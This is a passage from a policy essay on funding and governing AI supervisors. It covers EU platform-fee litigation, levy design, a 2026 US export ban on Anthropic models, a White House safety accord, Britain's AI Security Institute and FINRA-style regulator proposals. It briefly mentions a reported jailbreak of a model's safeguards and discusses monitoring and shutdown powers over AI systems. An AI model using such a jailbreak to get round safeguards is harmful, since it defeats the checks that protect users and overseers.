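The Commission needed comparable user counts for each service to divide the first year's costs, but the companies counted in different ways, and some treated their methods as confidential. The Commission therefore used estimates from two outside data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service, and attached a description of the method to each company's bill.

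On 10 September 2025, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the 2023 bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) accepts that the Commission may use a single method and outside data, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. The judges objected to the procedure. The Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed method in a delegated act, a general regulation on which it must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object before it takes effect. The Commission had instead put the method in an annex to individual bills, which did not go through this process. The judges were not persuaded by its argument that a detailed regulation might need updating every year.

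The judges did not rule on TikTok's other arguments, including its challenges to the profit cap and to how the Commission passes on unpaid amounts. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) describes the wins as procedural and adds that nobody yet knows whether the outside user counts are fair.

Although the court annulled the bills, it let the Commission keep the money for now, because it had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and an immediate refund to TikTok and the companies with similar cases could have left the Commission without the means to supervise. The Commission has to adopt a proper method and issue new bills within a reasonable time, no more than 12 months after the judgment becomes final. The Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission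 filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The TikTok judgment is also under appeal, so the 12 months can't start until those appeals end.

Euronews (2025) counted five lawsuits over the levy in March 2025, and the Commission listed eleven a year later. Amazon, which was due to pay nothing in the first year, is suing over its 2025 bill. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), the newest complaints concern group-wide profit and how users are counted. Even so, every company paid its 2025 bill on time, €54.8 million in all. The Commission kept its income even after losing in court, while the US consumer bureau's funding stopped during a legal dispute over the word "earnings".

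The founders of an AI supervisor should probably expect lawsuits even over a small levy, since large platforms are suing over a levy of at most 0.05% of their profits. The founders could limit the damage by writing the counting method into the law itself and requiring companies to pay before disputing the levy.

### An AI developer joins the list

The EU does not appear to have adopted an annual fee for supervising AI developers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* describes a May 2026 deal that clarified when the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built on a company's own model, but it mentions no levy to fund that supervision. The Commission also does not seem eager to extend the idea. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reports that the Commission had no plans for a fee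 under that act, its competition law for the biggest technology companies.

The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI developer, has suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% on revenue from AI models sold in Europe, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, which relays a report by the news agency AFP. The money would go to creators and cultural industries, not to a supervisor, and AI companies would get more legal certainty about copyright in return.

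On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings an AI developer under the platform fee. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). If the Commission's own count agrees, ChatGPT will have a weight of about 3.2 in the fee calculation, more than three times that of the smallest services. Its duties begin around the start of 2027, so OpenAI should receive its first full bill in November 2027, with a cap based on its 2026 profit.

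The cap on OpenAI's fee may well be zero. OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, but press reports described losses of billions of dollars a year up to 2025. If it also made a loss in 2026, it will pay nothing, and Google, Meta and the others will cover its share. If it made a profit of $1 billion, it will pay at most $500,000.

### Profit or revenue

AI developers can have large revenue and no profit because they spend so much on computing power and staff. If a developer had revenue of $65 billion a year and costs of $70 billion, a charge on its net income would raise nothing. A charge of 0.1% of its revenue would raise $65 million, roughly what the Commission collects from all the platforms together. Even if the developer made a profit of $6.5 billion, a charge of 0.05% of that profit would raise only $3.25 million. A profit-based charge also falls when a developer spends more on building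 stronger models, which is when a supervisor would have the most work.

The $65 billion comes from an August 2026 Reuters report, based on a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that level by the end of July. The figures for OpenAI are no firmer. Press reports put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September. The second figure also came from unnamed sources, and sales seem unlikely to have grown that much in six weeks.

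Annualised revenue, or run rate, also differs from a year's revenue because it is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $5.4 billion over a year, its run rate ends at about $65 billion, but its sales for the year total only about $38 billion. A 0.1% levy on the revenue in its audited accounts would raise about $38 million, not $65 million. Companies can also count sales through a cloud partner before or after the partner takes its cut.

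These uncertainties matter less if developers share a fixed total in proportion to revenue. Suppose a supervisor needs $100 million, Anthropic's revenue is $65 billion, OpenAI's is $70 billion, and all other developers together have $35 billion (an invented figure). Anthropic would pay $38 million and OpenAI $41 million. If OpenAI's revenue were actually $40 billion, its bill would fall to $29 million and Anthropic's would rise to $46 million. Each company therefore has a reason to dispute the other's accounts.

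### Revenue, computing power or agents

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax on the AI sector could give its regulators a steady income. They want a tax base that the authorities can measure, and they warn that companies may move their activity to wherever the tax is lowest.

A levy on revenue is fairly easy to check and fairly hard to avoid. Auditors already check revenue, and a levy on sales to customers in a country applies wherever the seller is based. It is hardest to avoid for companies that sell little except AI. A company that adds AI agents to an office package can claim that customers pay for the package, and one that gives its model away has no revenue from it. A flat minimum fee for every designated developer would solve some of this problem. The larger problem is that the supervisor could depend on a few companies for its funding. In the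 example above, two companies pay 79% of its budget.

Computing power is harder to tie to the country where the agents work. A developer could serve a country's grocers from data centres abroad and pay nothing in that country. Electricity is a convenient stand-in for computing power because utilities already meter it, but Faivre and Cen point out that AI's use of it is hard to separate from other uses. The payers would be at least as concentrated, because developers rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies could easily afford the charge, but all three have invested in leading AI developers, so they might dislike an order against one of those developers almost as much as the developer would.

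The number of deployed agents is the easiest base for a levy to manipulate, though it sounds closest to the danger. If the maker of the grocers' model paid for each agent, it could replace a hundred ordering agents with one that orders for all hundred shops. This would cut its bill by 99% and make the shops more dependent on a single fault. The law would also have to specify whether to count agents that other agents start for a few seconds, and the Commission has already had trouble counting platform users. Counting the shops that a model serves would remove the incentive to merge agents, though resellers could still report too few customers.

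Charging the businesses that use agents, by their number of agents or shops, could spread the cost more widely, but billing thousands of small grocers would cost a lot and raise little. It would be simpler to charge large users, such as banks, supermarket chains and payment companies, on their revenue. If they paid half of the $100 million, the two big developers' combined share would fall from 79% to about 40%. Each developer would still pay around a fifth, a larger share than Washington Mutual's, so the supervisor would still need the fixed total. The large users would also have a stake in how well the supervisor did its job, and might provide some of the organised support that Posen thinks an independent body needs.

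## Oversight run by the government of the day: the United States and Britain in 2026

The EU's levy pays for officials who work under a published law, but in 2026 the White House supervised AI developers without a new law, agency or levy. In June it stopped Anthropic from offering its two newest models and pressed OpenAI to restrict one of its own. It lifted both restrictions within weeks, after private talks. Britain's government has a much better-funded institute for testing such models, but the institute can't order a company to do anything.

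### From a voluntary review to an export ban

Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit software weaknesses at a speed that alarmed officials and business leaders, so the company first released it only to selected partners. The White House drafted an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, the draft gave the government 90 days for each review, and Trump put off signing it after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway newsletter, 2026) quotes Trump on 21 May saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China.

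Trump signed a milder order on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). It asked companies to submit their models voluntarily 30 days before release. According to Tech Policy Press, the test for deciding which models count as powerful is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on each model.

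Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went beyond requests and ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by anyone who was not American. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the public. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which ones were foreign. Its older models stayed available.

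The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes the "is informed" letter, which the department had already used to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. The department can send such a letter directly to one company without first writing a public rule. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and the national-security law website Lawfare says that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

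According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the danger in any detail. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the claim, and The Next Web (2026) adds that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also makes its own AI models, so its motives are hard to guess.

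Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model under this standard. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but officials don't seem to have published their evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

In late June the department let some government-approved organisations use Mythos again, after Anthropic dealt with risks that neither side disclosed. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The order of 2 June had asked only for a voluntary review, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reasonably asks how voluntary the review is if the government can follow it with an export ban.

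The White House also asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Eastland and Cook, who reported on these talks for Bloomberg in July, write that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing the model, and that both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the problems it had found.

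### A voluntary accord and a task force

Three months after the June order, the government had still not published the review procedure. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now wants officials to use for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks:

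1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but did not sign.

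The third layer has the same weakness as the American system of bank charters. The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no common test, so a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire another, much as Countrywide moved to a different supervisor. The four layers also cover each company separately, so two companies could both pass their audits even if grocers' agents built on one company's model could set off a reaction in agents built on the other's.

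On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which must report within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as the force's head and, among its members, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Congress meant the commission to be independent, but its chairman now also serves on a White House task force that answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

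The force's first stated purpose is to keep America ahead in the technology, though Trump also promised it would protect the interests of all Americans and consult consumers and religious groups. The Justice Department has set up a task force to work with it. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, that group can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle. This notice could stop two offices from pursuing the same company in contradictory ways. It also gives political appointees an early chance to stop a case, possibly without anyone outside the department finding out.

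### Fast orders and unpublished criteria

The June ban is good evidence that a politically directed body can act quickly against a leading AI firm. Anthropic switched off its newest products on the day the letter arrived, while the last stage of the stability council's review of MetLife took 17 months. Officials did not have to hold a vote or hearing or show how likely an attack was.

The same features make the order a poor model for a systemic supervisor. The government published no criteria before or after the ban. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the same treatment, it would have learned more by asking the White House than by reading the order. When officials lifted the ban, the public didn't learn what Anthropic had changed or whether the original concern had been justified.

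Secret criteria also affect whether a developer spends money on safety testing or on lobbying. Suppose a developer faces a 20% chance of a forced withdrawal that would cost it 100, and extra safety testing costs 10. If the developer knows what the government will look for, the testing might cut that chance to 5%, which saves 15 on average, so it is worth buying. If the developer has to guess, the same testing might cut the chance only to 15%, which saves 5, so the developer skips it. Spending 3 on lobbyists might cut the chance to 10%, which saves 10. These numbers are invented, but a developer that can't predict a decision has a strong incentive to build relationships with the officials who will make it.

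Free-market analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer expect a different harm. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they predict that unexplained orders will make companies slow to release useful models. Cato Institute, which also usually opposes regulation, wants Congress to pass a framework so that a few officials can't decide such questions unchecked. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress has written into law.

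Officials can easily reverse their own orders, which is sometimes useful. A supervisor that suspends the grocers' ordering agents should restore them once the maker has fixed the fault. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, while MetLife waited 15 months for a court to overturn its designation. But if officials can lift a ban in private talks, a company can also bargain its way out of one.

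Export controls are also the wrong tool for most failures between agents. To stop the milk shortage, the Commerce Department would have to forbid foreigners to use the grocers' model and hope that its maker shut the model down for everybody. A shutdown would also cut off clinics and schools that used the model for other things. The department could not use an export ban to require a cap on order sizes, a much smaller measure that would have solved the problem.

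### The argument over "presidential regulation"

The June ban looks like an example of a wider practice described in *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025). According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, they define it as a president using his own powers, from the Constitution or older laws, to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Presidents of both parties have done this. Trump put tariffs on steel in his first term, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, to create rules for AI.

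Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that this kind of regulation is "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than a law or an ordinary agency rule. An agency that writes a rule must usually publish a draft and consider comments, but a president does not have to, and can choose whom to consult. Courts defer to presidents on foreign affairs, and almost any economic question can be tied to a foreign country. Meyer and Sitaraman reject the argument that a president's decisions are democratic simply because the whole country elected him, since a law needs the agreement of representatives from across the country.

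Their article came out before the June ban, but *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the article's criticism to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The criticism does not fit exactly, because a department issued the order under an export control law. But that law exempts such decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so a company has about as little protection as it would against the president.

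The administration's first argument is competition with China. Its July 2025 AI plan says that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance", as the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recounts. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models, and Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models. On this view, a permanent regulator with formal procedures would slow American companies every month, while an occasional intervention does them little harm. Models also change so fast that a law written this year might regulate the wrong thing next year.

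The government has a sound reason to keep its test for dangerous hacking ability secret, because foreign spies could use a published test to work out which attacks it can detect. But the government could still publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

The argument about China also counts against the June ban. A rule that shuts out every foreigner gives customers abroad a reason to buy Chinese models, which Washington can't switch off. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and argues that it harms safety and governance worldwide. According to The Next Web, some AI executives considered it more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. As Lawfare warned in May, when the first draft order seemed dead, giving up formal rules leaves the government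 bargaining over access in private, with different terms each time.

### How firms reach the president

Supervision by the White House gives companies one place to take their objections. Industry complaints helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a bad idea. Companies also lobby Congress. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI rules, and promised to rewrite parts of it after it leaked.

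AI companies and their investors also spent money on the midterm elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums were announced before the campaign, and the totals spent by election day may be quite different. The money's effect is hard to judge because it went to opposing sides and voters already cared about the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

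The clearest case of personal influence involves Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. According to Lau and colleagues, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had become close to Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by May.

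The Commerce Department also spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was smuggling chips. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after press reports, Commerce put trade restrictions on Megaspeed. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

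Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion of market value in the following days. On 17 November its board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. A president has no formal say in who runs a private company. The directors may have had good commercial reasons to change their minds, but Nvidia also sells products that it cannot export without the government's permission.

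Trump's interest in share prices may be part of the explanation. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he sees AI as an engine of the American stock market. In July, officials sped up work on clearer rules for the industry after Kimi K3 set off a fall in AI shares. Falling prices can therefore push the government towards regulation or away from it, depending on what investors fear. But a supervisor who knew the president was watching the market would find it much harder to suspend a big company's agents, because the share price could drop within minutes.

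The US government treated Anthropic harshly in June and Nvidia's chief executive kindly in November. The cases concern different problems, and Anthropic's may have been more urgent, but officials who have to guess how the president feels about a company can now learn from both.

### What the new Congress says it will do

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and will take control of both in January 2027. Their firmest plans are for investigations. Senate leader Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership, and five senior Democratic senators want to know why the president intervened with Nvidia's board. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already answered questions at a public Senate hearing on 3 December. Democrats also plan to examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents.

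There is less agreement about laws. The proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to ensure a company can stop its own systems. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill on frontier models so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet accepted the changes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but incoming chairs of existing committees have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction.

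A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans support limits, and in November House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. But after *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the heads of an independent supervisor even if Congress created it over his objection. Congress can investigate without his signature. It could at least force officials to explain the June ban, though only about nine months later, and it would have to repeat the process for the next ban.

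### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for roughly three and a half years at its budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, a centre within the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's annual budget is nearly nine times as large, and Britain spends about forty times as much per resident.

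The British institute's funding pays for more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to leave companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute had early access to Mythos and helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic cited those tests when it disputed the June ban with the American government. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, thinks the institute would be a good candidate to evaluate companies' models.

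The British institute has little protection on most of the five parts of independence. It belongs to a government department, so a minister can change its priorities, and it can't make its own rules. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The Commerce Department renamed the American centre a few months later, also dropping the word "safety", and neither change needed a vote. Parliament can also cut the British institute's funding, but because that money comes from taxpayers, its staff's pay doesn't depend on pleasing the companies it tests.

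The institute does need the companies' cooperation. They give it access voluntarily and bind its staff to strict non-disclosure agreements. If it published a harsh report on one company's model, that company could withhold its next one. There is no public sign that this has happened, and companies benefit when skilled outsiders find faults in their models. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the institute softens its findings to keep its access. The institute can also lose access without either it or the company deciding to end it. The June ban on foreign nationals, as worded, would have covered the institute's British testers.

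The column in Mint argues for giving the institute the power to enforce its findings. That would end its dependence on consent if the law also made access compulsory. It would also make the minister's control much more important, since he could then stop orders as well as reports. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain would be tempted to stop them.

At present, the institute could find the fault in the grocers' ordering model only if the maker let it look. The institute would then tell the maker, which might fix the fault that week or wait until after a product launch. The minister could telephone the company, and that could well work. If it didn't, the grocers might never hear about the fault.

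## Proposals of 2026 for an AI regulator, and who would pay for it

In 2026, AI companies, scholars and politicians proposed permanent bodies to replace export bans and voluntary testing. The proposal with the most support from the companies is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and charges them for it. Critics of this proposal prefer a public regulator, or auditors who check every company against one written standard.

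### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization that nearly every firm trading securities for the public has to join. It has more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. It writes rules of conduct, examines firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the business.

The government doesn't appoint FINRA's leaders. FINRA (2023) told Congress that member firms elect several of its governors and that public governors from outside the industry hold a majority on the board. The board chooses the public governors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, can remove a governor, but only after a hearing and for stated reasons such as failing to enforce the rules. A president has no direct power over the governors, though since *Slaughter* he can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners.

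FINRA's members pay fees that depend on their revenue, their trading and how many brokers they employ, and Congress doesn't vote on FINRA's budget. The average member pays about 0.03% of the total. Large firms pay far more, but expelling a firm usually has little effect on FINRA's income.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. According to the Cato Institute, Congress responded to gaps in self-regulation in 1975 by giving the SEC more power to change self-regulatory bodies' rules, add its own and enforce the law directly.

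In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a Utah broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Otherwise, a private body would be closing a business without any government official agreeing to it. A private supervisor that suspended the grocers' ordering agents would face the same objection. Legislators could answer it by requiring the overseeing agency to keep an official on duty who must confirm or cancel each suspension within hours.

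### Two plans for a FINRA for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea to Thomas's own proposal in April. Google published a version in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known one, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a standards body under federal oversight that would test the most capable models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, whichever country it came from.

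The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Rival companies that agreed to slow down without government involvement would risk an antitrust case, so they would benefit from its oversight.

Under Hassabis's proposal, industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and computing power are expensive. Independent experts and open-source developers would have seats on the board. Hassabis doesn't say who would choose the members, who could remove them or how many seats the labs would get.

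His plan covers only models that reach a set level on capability benchmarks. The grocers' agents could easily run on a cheap model below that level, and the body would not test it even if every shop in the country depended on it. A threshold based on how many businesses rely on a model would cover this case.

The Trump administration was working on a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, the new regulator would report to the SEC and give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan in July, when it was still unclear who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do. *Trump just explained why an AI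 agency cannot work. He is right*, by the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), instead describes the body as reporting to a Treasury official. The administration doesn't appear to have published the plan since, and the Super Intelligence Force may revive or drop it.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission both oversee self-regulatory organizations, but Fortune (2026) overlooks the latter when it calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organizations. Neither agency's law was written for AI models, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the tests could become compulsory.

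Congress has copied FINRA outside finance before. In 2020 it created a private authority for horse racing, which charges the racing industry fees and works under the Federal Trade Commission. Appeals courts disagreed about whether the authority had too much power of its own, and in 2022 Congress had to give the commission more control over the authority's rules.

### Arguments over an industry-funded body

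The most practical argument for a FINRA for AI, made in the Lawfare article *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, is that industry funding would let the body pay market wages without the limits on government salaries. FINRA has paid its chief executive around $3 million a year, more than ten times what the chair of the SEC earns. Some engineers take a pay cut to work for Britain's institute, but a supervisor that needed several hundred engineers couldn't count on that.

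The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) adds the argument that frontier AI develops faster than federal rulemaking, which often takes more than a year. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter. The Washington Examiner had published a case for abolishing FINRA only a year earlier, calling it opaque and unaccountable.

Supporters also answer the charge of industry capture. The Lawfare article points out that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and says a self-regulatory body would replace this with a formal, public process that includes outsiders. I doubt it would replace the lobbying, since brokerage firms pay for FINRA and still lobby Congress and the SEC.

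Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wrote a paper for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026 on the lessons of FINRA. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that he thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a wider regulatory system. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has been writing since the 1930s, with the backing of a government agency. AI has no comparable body of law, so a FINRA for AI would mostly enforce standards it had written with the companies' help.

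FINRA's record is also mixed. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help. In 2009 FINRA's own review of Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion found that FINRA had received several warnings years earlier. It failed to act partly because it was unsure whether the certificates he was selling fell within its authority. A supervisor of AI agents would constantly face the same kind of doubt over failures that pass from grocers to wholesalers to payment companies.

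In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable but think its funding could ruin it. They compare this risk to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. A public majority on the board helps, but they warn that members' interests can shift until the majority no longer represents the public.

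The comparison with FINRA also fails because of the number of firms sharing the cost. If five AI developers split it equally, each would pay 20%, more than 600 times the average FINRA member's share.

Nguyen and colleagues also raise a problem that FINRA has never had. A finding about a model's hacking ability could itself be a military secret, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. But treating all its findings as secrets would effectively turn it into an intelligence agency.

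Their remedy is to use neutral money from outside the industry to pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", and to have the companies pay for shared testing equipment. This protects the definitions, where a company could gain most from influence. But if the neutral money came from Congress, the people writing the standards would depend on the kind of yearly vote that OFHEO faced.

### Standards and auditors instead of an agency

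Gadinis argues that, under *Slaughter*, any new federal agency would answer to the president, so he would rather build on what the companies already do. He points to their published safety frameworks and to Microsoft's internal reviews of sensitive uses, which have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once stopped the company from putting live facial recognition on police body cameras. He finds that an independent check is missing, and that it would need a written standard and outside auditors.

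He models his proposal on accounting. An international committee of accountants began writing standards in 1973. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, a new board replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

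Since 2002, US federal law has required listed companies to fund the country's accounting standards board through a compulsory fee based on their size, a method that an AI body could copy. Thousands of companies pay, so the board does not depend much on any one of them. A standards body for AI could come close to that independence only if businesses that use AI also paid, not just the few that develop it.

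Private standard-setters can still give in to political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee threatened to legislate unless the Financial Accounting Standards Board relaxed a rule on how banks valued their assets, and the board relaxed it three weeks later.

Accounting also shows how auditors can fail. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about $52 million from it in 2000, roughly half for consulting. Enron collapsed the following year. Gadinis's standard would tell auditors what to check, but a company that chose and paid its auditor could still influence the findings. His plan also has no emergency power. A standard could require a cap on the size of agents' orders, and an auditor could report that the grocers' agents had none, but somebody else would have to suspend the agents.

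### Public regulators

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Several proposals for public bodies have similar aims.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein wants the law to state the emergency power explicitly, probably with court review. He offers these ideas as preliminary notes and is unsure whether companies should fund the commission. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members, though Sunstein has also suggested that a president promise not to dismiss an AI regulator's heads.

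Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act, published on 1 October, goes further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter, as a bank does, and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would handle smaller ones and supervise compliance. Federal inspectors could order a company to shut down its systems, so this is one of the few proposals that would let officials stop the grocers' agents directly.

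Charter fees would pay for the authority, so revoking a charter might cost it money unless the law fixed the total fees. Congress is also an odd choice to license the largest companies. If it granted and renewed charters by ordinary law, the president could veto a company's renewal, as Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's, and every large developer would have a reason to spend heavily on whichever party it expected to win.

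New York has already passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also creates an office for this work in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor appoints the department's head with the state Senate's consent and can dismiss that person at any time. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, and the amended act appears to let it charge large AI developers for the office in the same way.

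The office has little power over a rich company. The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 25 minutes. The act doesn't appear to let the office suspend a model. But *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it doesn't prevent New York from giving the office's head a fixed term and protection from removal without cause. Congress could still override the state's law.

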